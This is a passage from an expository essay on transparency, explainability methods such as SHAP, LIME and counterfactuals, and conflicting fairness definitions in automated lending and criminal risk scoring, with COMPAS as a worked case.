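Companies more often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. A vendor of a credit formula has little left to sell once anyone can copy it. Wan and colleagues suggest that foundation model companies treat their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from discussing their training data. Avoiding lawsuits is a different motive from protecting an invention, because secrecy about training data also keeps possible claimants from learning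 whether a company used their work. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the data, computing power and other inputs to its model, so a company can disclose all this and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies tend to score higher.

People can also use disclosed rules to game a system. If she knew the formula, the applicant who was refused at £40,000 could work out that claiming an income of £44,200 would get her the loan. The lender can deal with this by checking payslips, and it would not be gaming if she started paying her bills on time instead. Secrecy is easier to defend for a fraud detector, because fraudsters who know what triggers it can avoid doing those things. The operator can still disclose that the detector exists. Canada's register, for example, lists a tax agency system that looks for fraudulent transactions in billions of past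 records and access logs.

A common answer to all these conflicts is to give different audiences different access. The lender could tell each applicant that a model scored her and which facts it used, publish a model card with error rates for each group, and let an auditor examine the data and the formula in confidence. For registers, Peljto and colleagues propose a short entry for the general public, with a link to the model card or datasheet for specialists. A recent proposal for a German national register likewise divides its 30 fields into public and internal ones.

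Governments already restrict access in this way, sometimes where the stakes for individuals are highest. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out steps for handling sensitive information. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to be registered in a non-public section of the European database. Canada's public entry for SSAName3 suggests a government can reveal at least the existence and purpose of a border system. When the whole entry is confidential, people outside government depend on the officials who can read it, and cannot easily tell whether those officials have read it.

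## Explainability: how a decision is explained, and whether the explanation is true

According to premise 2, explanation methods give people a true and understandable account of the model. If the lender uses its short formula with two inputs, the formula is itself the account, so the account matches the model. But if the lender uses a neural network and runs a separate program to explain its scores, the explanation may misdescribe the network.

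### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The lender's formula is an interpretable model. So is a small decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they missed a payment last year. Baker and Xiang list both kinds as explainable by design, but note that simple models become harder to follow as they take in more inputs. Combining models also makes them harder to follow. One tree may fit on a page, but a random forest pools the outputs of many trees, so researchers who use one often need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

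Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as a single refusal, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. One global method, permutation importance, shuffles one column of the data, such as income, among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses. A large loss shows the model relies on income. However, if the data also include rent, which rises with income, the model can still get much of the same information from rent, so income will look less important than it is.

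Another global method plots the average score as one input changes. Baker and Xiang warn that the average can hide opposite effects. If a larger loan raised the scores of half the applicants and lowered the scores of the other half by the same amount, the plot would be a flat line. A refused applicant needs a local explanation because an input may not affect her score the way it affects the average.

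### Feature attribution and the Shapley formula

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. The best-known method is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score.

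Suppose the lender has a black-box model that uses income and postcode, and it gives an applicant a 0.40 probability of repaying. Without any information about her, the best estimate of her score would be the average for all applicants, 0.50. Her income alone would raise the estimate to 0.60, and her postcode alone would lower it to 0.35. SHAP has to divide the total change, from 0.50 to 0.40, between the two inputs.

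The difficulty is that each input's effect depends on which one the program learns first. SHAP deals with this by trying every order and taking the average:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 to 0.60: +0.10 | 0.60 to 0.40: −0.20 |
| Postcode first | 0.35 to 0.40: +0.05 | 0.50 to 0.35: −0.15 |
| Average | +0.075 | −0.175 |

The two averages add up to −0.10, which is the whole change. On this account, her income helped her, but her postcode hurt her more.

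The general formula does the same for any number of inputs. Let v(S) be the expected score when the program knows only the inputs in the set S, and let n be the number of inputs. The share of input i is then:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change i makes when it joins S. With two inputs, the first bracket is 1/2 for both the empty set and the set containing the other input, which gives the simple averages in the table. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

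Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of effects, only Shapley values have three properties: the effects add up to the score, a missing input has an effect of zero, and an input's effect never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof does not establish whether these are the properties a refused applicant needs.

SHAP also requires choices that its formula does not settle. A model cannot run without a postcode, so the program substitutes other people's postcodes and averages the results. Ideally, it would take them from people with the applicant's income. A common shortcut is to take them from everyone, which treats the inputs as unrelated and can produce combinations that are rare in reality, such as very high earners in the poorest streets.

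SHAP values also depend on the group of people used for comparison, even for a model as simple as the lender's original formula. When a model is a weighted sum of unrelated inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose applicants on average earn £30,000 and have missed half a payment. For the woman who earns £40,000 and has missed one payment, income contributes 0.5 × (4 − 3) = +0.5 to s, the formula's sum before it is converted to a probability, and the missed payment contributes −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.4.

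If we compare her with approved applicants only, who might earn £50,000 on average and have missed no payments, her income contributes −0.5 and her missed payment −0.8. Her income now counts against her instead of in her favour, though both calculations are correct. The comparison with all applicants explains why her score differs from the average, while the one with approved applicants comes closer to explaining why the lender refused her.

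### LIME and counterfactual explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single case. To explain why a lender's model refused an application, LIME would make thousands of altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one and a different postcode in another, and run them all through the model. It would then fit a weighted sum of the applicant's details to the scores, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The result might be that, for applicants like this one, an extra £1,000 of income adds about one percentage point to the score.

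LIME can reveal real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to sort messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, and it correctly sorted 94% of the messages kept out of training. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Anyone could confirm the fault by counting words in the data.

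The method works badly where the model's behaviour is too irregular for a weighted sum to approximate, even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting how well the simple model fits. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect and found a median of 0.545. The fit was below 0.5 for about a fifth of the explanations, so in those cases the simple model missed more than half of the variation it was supposed to explain.

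A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving one to everyone who receives an automated decision, to help them understand it, contest it or get a better result next time. The lender could tell the woman on £40,000 that it would have approved her if she had earned £44,200, or if she had not missed a payment. The lender can check each statement by changing one number and rerunning the model, and it does not have to reveal the formula.

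Counterfactual explanations are therefore the easiest kind to make true, but they are very incomplete. Many changes would have reversed the refusal, and someone has to choose which to mention. Wachter and colleagues prefer small changes but don't specify how to measure smallness, and they suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. They also note that some inputs are harder to change than others. For example, a past missed payment cannot be undone, although it will eventually drop out of a formula that counts only the past year.

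### What counts as faithful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Researchers measure it in many ways, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, is whether the output stays the same when only the inputs listed in the explanation are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, is whether the output changes when those inputs are removed.

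A hypothetical lender refuses anyone with a short credit history or a large card debt, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only her credit history passes the test of sufficiency, because a short history is enough for a refusal. It fails the test of comprehensiveness, because the lender would still refuse her for her debt if her history were longer. Both results are correct because the tests check different claims, and the explanation leaves unclear which claim is meant.

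Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation's purpose must determine how its faithfulness is measured. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the refused applicant with an approved one and names the inputs that contribute most to the difference in the model's output.

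Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, so credit history and card use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Correcting either her credit history or her card use would have removed all 4 points, more than correcting either listed input. If the bank had recorded her card use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

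Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. The applicant with a short history and a large debt would get no reason, because she would still be refused if only one of them changed. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that works for both cases. They do give good reasons for comparing a refused applicant with people who only just qualified, since the notice is meant to show her where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this comparison, although the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a considerably stronger applicant.

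### Testing explanations of images

Some explanations fail a more basic test because they barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network's output. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed, so they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the new highlights with the old ones.

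In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. The highlights for this network should differ from those for a properly trained one. Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant of it failed, producing almost the same pictures after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Their output looked much like that of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the network.

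Several other methods gave an intermediate result. After randomisation, their highlights still showed the outline of a bird, but the underlying numbers no longer matched the original ones on which parts counted for or against the answer. A person looking at the picture could easily have taken it for a valid explanation.

The choice of images affects these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation tests with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. This time guided backpropagation passed. It highlighted the relevant object when the network was trained and produced a visibly different picture when the network was random. If an image contains only one object, a method may highlight that object even for a random network, so failing the original test does not prove that the method is useless. Passing is also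 weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

### Disagreement between methods

Researchers can rarely compare an explanation with the truth, because if they knew how the model had reached its output, they would not need the explanation. They can more easily compare explanations with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

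Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each, and another described criminal defendants with seven. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants than about the defendants, possibly because 20 inputs can be ranked in many more ways. They disagreed most about text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words held the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed when both worked with patches of the picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

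In a separate survey, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A lender could therefore give an applicant whichever reason came from the software its data scientist prefers.

Two explanations can disagree even when both describe the model correctly. In the lender's formula, a missed payment changes s by 0.8 and £10,000 of income changes it by 0.5, so a method that reports sensitivity to small changes ranks missed payments first. SHAP compares the woman with the average applicant and ranks income (0.5) ahead of missed payments (0.4). Someone who receives only a ranked list cannot tell this kind of disagreement from an error.

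### The newest evaluations

Studies from 2026 find that faithfulness varies a good deal with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that predict about equally well. On California housing data, each method violated the study's faithfulness condition in 6% of cases. On wine quality data, SHAP violated it in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. Both methods did far better than random explanations on both datasets, so their explanations carried information about the models.

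Explanations may be least reliable when a model is wrong, which is when people most need them. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared LIME with a version of SHAP and a simpler method that removes inputs one at a time. Faithfulness tended to be lower for cases that the models got wrong, especially with LIME. According to the study, some faithfulness scores may also be too high, because measuring faithfulness alters the inputs in much the same way as the explanation method does.

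An explanation can also be faithful to a model whose reliance on particular inputs is partly accidental. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examined what happens when developers retrain a model on the same data and change only the random numbers used in training. SHAP's ranking of the most important inputs was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. This happens because some inputs carry nearly the same information. In lending data, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income are closely related, so one version of a model may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate version mainly on the ratio.

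Caraker and colleagues prove that no method can solve this problem completely. A faithful ranking must put income first for one version of the model and the debt ratio first for the other, so it cannot also be stable, which would require the same ranking for both. A method can avoid this conflict only by declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to less than 1%. However, the average describes the whole group of models, and the lender may have used only one of them to refuse the applicant. Her explanation would then be stable but might not be true of her own case.

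People can also draw false conclusions from an accurate attribution. A model might give a score of 0.7 to applicants with incomes between £35,000 and £45,000 and 0.4 to all others. If a third of applicants fall in that band, the average score is 0.5, and SHAP attributes +0.2 to the income of an applicant who earns £40,000. She might infer that a pay rise would help, but one that took her above £45,000 would lower her score to 0.4.

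Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, and which treat each input separately when the model does. For models as flexible as neural networks, nobody can rely on such a method to do better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise the score. The theorem rules out a guarantee across all such models, so SHAP may still describe a particular one correctly. The result does not apply to simple weighted sums. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, by changing the input many times and recording how the score responds.

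Premise 2 is therefore too broad. A counterfactual is true if the lender has run the altered application through the model, and a SHAP value can be a correct share of a score. But neither describes the model as a whole, and people may mistake a correct answer to one question for the answer to another. Explanations are safest when the lender states exactly what the explanation claims and someone else can test that claim on the model.

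### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid most of these problems by using interpretable models when the stakes are high. She writes that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it does not know whether her case is one of those.

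An explanation that always predicts a model's output may still give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and said that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, without using race itself. Her point is about how COMPAS works, not whether its results are fair.

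Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with highlights to explain why a network might label it a Siberian husky, and nearly identical highlights to explain why it might label it a transverse flute. The highlights show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Explaining a black box with a second model also gives its operators two models to check for faults, the black box and the one that explains it.

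Her argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against a simple model meant to stand in for the whole black box. It is weaker against an explanation of one decision, which can be true without reproducing everything else the model does. For example, the lender's statement that £44,200 would have been enough is exactly right about its formula, although nobody could reconstruct the formula from the statement.

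Interpretable models also have advantages that do not depend on this argument. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one with a 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, and a defendant who cannot see how the score works will struggle to show that a mistake mattered. A judge also needs to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this.

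### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The usual objection to simple models is that they make worse predictions. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP partly because complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that simplicity must reduce accuracy. She argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful inputs such as age and income.

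Her main example is a list of three rules that a computer program learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Its rates of correct and incorrect predictions on these records were similar to those of COMPAS. This shows that COMPAS gained nothing from its 130 factors there, but the comparison is with one commercial product, not the best possible black box.

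Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Larger gains came from correcting errors in the data, which people noticed only because they could follow what the models were doing.

In lending, the evidence is less favourable to her. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reviews a decade of comparisons and reports that models built from many decision trees predict best. It describes their lead over logistic regression, the type of formula our lender uses, as "material but not overwhelming". In the study's own tests, two such models also beat every neural network. A lender that chose a neural network for data of this kind might therefore give up interpretability and still not get the most accurate predictions.

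Whether a modest gain in accuracy justifies a black box depends partly on who benefits. On a million loans, even a slightly better model could save a lender a lot of money and approve some good payers who would otherwise have been refused. Opacity mainly harms the applicants whom the model wrongly refuses. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, whose makers earn money from the score while defendants may spend extra time in prison if it is wrong.

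She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would be easier to adopt because nobody would have to decide in advance how much accuracy is worth giving up. But an organisation could comply by making a half-hearted attempt at an interpretable model, and good ones take time and expertise to build.

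Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, extend Rudin's criticism but put less weight on her remedy. They argue that explaining black boxes is paradoxical, because a model with a completely faithful explanation would no longer be a black box. Among other changes, they want experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems that do well. A bank's customers could learn from certification that its model is usually right, but an applicant the bank refused would still not know why, and the model might have been wrong about her.

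Shanklin and colleagues partly answer both papers. If faithfulness always concerns a particular claim about a model, an explanation can be faithful to that claim while leaving out the rest. This supports the use of some post-hoc explanations, but only where the organisation has stated its claim precisely, and an ordinary ranked list of inputs is not a precise claim.

### Language models that state their own reasons

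If a lender asks a large language model to assess a loan application, the model can produce a recommendation followed by a paragraph of reasons. Afroogh and colleagues call this self-explanation. The paragraph is much easier to read than a chart of SHAP values, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

A lender can test a language model's stated reasons by changing the input. For example, it could submit the same application with two different postcodes, several times each because the model's answers can vary by chance. If the recommendation changes consistently with the postcode but the stated reasons mention only income and savings, the explanation has left out something that affected the result. If the test finds no omission, that result covers only the inputs the lender changed.

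Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that language models have made Rudin's advice hard to follow, since "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes taking the decision away from the language model. In his example, a system for assessing claims to state benefits, a language model reads the claimant's documents and extracts facts such as employment status, income and residence. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how the relevant facts affect one another's probabilities, then works out the result. Experts specify the network in advance, so a claimant can object to a particular step in it. Another language model puts the result into plain English.

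The proposal confines the black box to reading and writing, but errors can still enter there. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network's inferences will be valid but based on the wrong income. Leonelli acknowledges that translating documents into the network's fixed categories is the least certain part of the design, and he describes an architecture but reports no tests of a working system. Lenders may not need anything so elaborate, because most of the facts in a loan application are already numbers. A logistic regression can score them once a person or a language model has read the documents and somebody has checked the figures.

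Other researchers look inside the network instead of relying on what it writes. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out how a model's parts, such as neurons and layers, combine to produce its output. Afroogh and colleagues support this work as technical analysis and distinguish it from post-hoc methods, which imitate a model from outside. They also warn that a correct account of the mechanism may be very complex. Such an account might help an engineer find out why a model misread a payslip, but the applicant would need someone to simplify it, and the simplified version could be wrong in the same ways as other explanations.

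## Fairness: the competing definitions and why they cannot all be met

Premise 3 of the argument for explainable AI is that a true account of a model reveals unfairness. To test this, people need to agree on what unfairness is, and they do not. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. Some of the best-known definitions conflict, so a lender that satisfies one will usually violate another.

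### Outcomes, procedures and information

An applicant whom the lender refuses could object to the outcome if the lender turns away more good payers from her group than from others. She could object to the procedure if the lender judged her by her postcode. She could also object to the information she received if the lender gave other applicants a reason they could act on and her one she could not understand. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use "epistemic fairness" to mean that all groups are equally able to understand and act on explanations.

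A lender can be fair in one of these respects and unfair in another. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model might favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. Approval rates would then be equal even though the model applied different rules to the groups. The most widely used definitions concern outcomes.

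### Definitions that compare groups

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval among members of group A.

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

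Demographic parity rests on the moral idea that groups have an equal claim to loans, jobs or university places, whatever has happened to them before. If past discrimination produced the gap between the base rates of 60% and 40%, demographic parity stops the lender from carrying that gap into its approvals. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could comply by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The definition also rules out perfect decisions. A lender that knew who would repay would approve 300 people in group A and 200 in group B, and to equalise those numbers it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would default.

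Hardt and colleagues propose equalised odds instead. The lender must approve the same share of good payers in each group, and also the same share of bad payers:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds holds that applicants who would behave the same way deserve the same chance of approval, whatever their group, so the model's mistakes should not fall more heavily on one group. A perfect model satisfies this definition. A lender whose model works badly for one group has to give up some accuracy for the other to meet it, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only applicants who would repay. Neither version guarantees sensible decisions, since a lender that approved half of all applicants at random would satisfy both.

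Predictive parity requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The idea is that a decision should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If approved applicants from group B repaid less often, an approval would be a less reliable sign of repayment for customers from that group. Calibration applies the same idea to scores. For example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should repay within each group.

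Suppose three lenders receive the same 1,000 applications, and each satisfies a different definition of fairness. All three approve 80% of the good payers in each group, or 240 people in group A and 160 in group B. They differ only in how many bad payers they approve. Each cell gives the figure for group A and then for group B.

| | Lender with demographic parity | Lender with equalised odds | Lender with predictive parity |
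|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 50%, 50% | 56%, 44% | 60%, 40% |
| Bad payers approved | 5%, 30% | 20%, 20% | 30%, 13.3% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 96%, 64% | 85.7%, 72.7% | 80%, 80% |

The lender with equalised odds approves 20% of the bad payers in each group, or 40 people in group A and 60 in group B. In total, it approves 280 applicants from group A, of whom 85.7% repay, and 220 from group B, of whom 72.7% repay. For the lender with predictive parity, the 240 good payers from group A must make up 80% of approvals, so it approves 300 people, including 60 of the 200 bad payers. In group B it approves 200 people, including 40 of the 300 bad payers.

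### Definitions that compare individuals

A lender can satisfy any of these definitions and still treat one person arbitrarily, because they all concern group averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Their definition, individual fairness, needs a measure d(x, y) of how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan, on a scale from 0 to 1. If p(x) is the probability that the lender approves applicant x, then every pair of applicants must satisfy:

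|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of approval must differ by no more than ten percentage points. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule. Applicants who score 0.59 and 0.61 may be almost identical, but a cut-off of 0.6 gives the first no chance of a loan and the second a 100% chance. To comply, the lender would have to decide borderline cases partly at random.

The difficulty is measuring similarity. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. But whoever sets it must decide, for example, whether living in a poor district makes one borrower relevantly different from another, and much of the disagreement about fairness is over such questions. Dwork and colleagues also prove that individual fairness guarantees roughly equal approval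 rates only if the two groups are similar by the chosen measure.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with herself. A decision about a member of group A is fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to group B:

P(D_A = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D_B = 1 | X = x, G = A)

X stands for the facts the lender has about the applicant. D_A is the decision she receives as a member of group A, and D_B is the one she would have received as a member of group B. Her group may have affected her job, her income and where she lives, so changing only the entry for her group is not enough. An analyst draws up a causal model of these influences and uses the known facts to estimate what her group did not affect, such as her qualifications. The analyst then switches her group in the model and works out how her other facts, and then the decision, would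 have changed.

The moral idea is that nobody should be denied a loan because they belong to a protected group. Deleting the protected attribute does not achieve this and can make a model less fair, as Kusner and colleagues show with the example of a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, but so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. A model that includes race can correct for their preference for red cars.

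Suppose prejudiced employers reject members of group B, some of whom then default on loans because they have no wages. Group membership has helped to cause those defaults, so even a lender that predicted every default correctly would violate counterfactual fairness. The definition also depends on a causal model that nobody can fully verify. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. For example, if a woman had been a man, she might have entered a different profession, and the analyst must decide whether to include that change.

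### Why the group definitions conflict

The three lenders could not have avoided their failures with better software, unless it made their predictions perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an equation that links four quantities within a group:

- p, the base rate (0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B)
- t, the share of good payers whom the lender approves
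- f, the share of bad payers whom it approves
- v, the share of approved applicants who repay, known as the positive predictive value

In a group of N people there are N × p good payers, and the lender approves N × p × t of them. They make up a share v of all approvals, so the lender approves (1 − v) / v bad payers for every good one. If we multiply the number of approved good payers by this ratio and divide by the N × (1 − p) bad payers in the group, we get:

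f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

When v and t are both 0.8, f is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30 in group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.133 in group B, as in the table. If two groups have the same v and t but different base rates, f has to differ. A lender that approves at least one applicant can make v, t and f all equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or if it never approves a bad payer, which makes v equal to 1 and f equal to 0 in both groups.

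Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require scores to be calibrated within each group. They also require good payers to have the same average score in both groups, and bad payers likewise. Call these averages y and x. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of good payers in it, so for our lender:

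Group A: 300y + 200x = 300

Group B: 200y + 300x = 200

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction, since every good payer scores 1 and every bad payer scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a loan officer's estimates. Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ, because a calibrated group's average score equals its base rate, so the groups cannot have the same average score. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes the conflict between predictive accuracy and equal error rates.

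### The dispute over COMPAS

These proofs appeared during a public argument about COMPAS, the risk score that Rudin criticises for its secrecy. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them the police arrested again within two years. Here, a false positive is a person whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk but the police did not arrest again.

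| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the results in the first two rows, which show that COMPAS violated equalised odds. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, which made COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. As Chouldechova explains, Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which COMPAS approximately satisfies, as the third row shows, and another group of ProPublica's critics relied on calibration. Each side had correct figures and used a reasonable definition of fairness.

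The police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants. Because these base rates differ, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Chouldechova considered keeping predictive parity while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. The tool would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants whom the police later rearrested, up from 28%.

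Chouldechova also shows how the unequal errors could lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of everyone whom COMPAS rates as higher risk. Among people who are not arrested again, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants, which is one year multiplied by the gap of 21.4 percentage points. Longer criminal records do not fully explain this gap. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

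Some philosophers nevertheless reject equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) does. A common reason is that error rates depend on who is in a group as well as on how a decision maker treats them. Our lender might have a calibrated score with only two values, 0.8 and 0.3. It approves everyone with the high score, 300 people in group A and 100 in group B, and refuses everyone else. It treats people with the same score alike, and 80% of those it approves in each group repay. But it refuses 20% of the good payers in group A and 60% of those in group B.

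To approve 80% of the good payers in group B, the lender would have to accept two-thirds of that group's low scorers, chosen at random, while refusing every low scorer in group A. People in group A could reasonably call that unfair. A good payer in group B could reply that the lender's data are a poor way to identify good payers like her, and that she should not be refused a loan as a result. Both complaints have force, and the mathematics does not determine which is stronger.

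Comparing men and women by Northpointe's own standard leads to a different conclusion. ProPublica found that among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, raises the underlying question of how to decide which groups to compare.

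### Attempts to live with the conflict

One response is to accept approximate fairness. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) allows error rates to differ between groups by up to a fixed amount. Our lender could approve 80% of good payers in both groups, 25% of bad payers in group A and 16% in group B. Of the approved applicants, 82.8% in group A and 76.9% in group B would then repay. The gap in repayment rates is about 6 points, compared with 13 under equalised odds, and the gap in approval rates for bad payers is 9 points, compared with almost 17 under predictive parity. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all the gaps can be very small only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

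Measured gaps can also be misleading. Ferrara shows that standard measures often indicate violations in small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, that are due only to chance, and that fixed thresholds miss real differences in large groups. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for each group's size.

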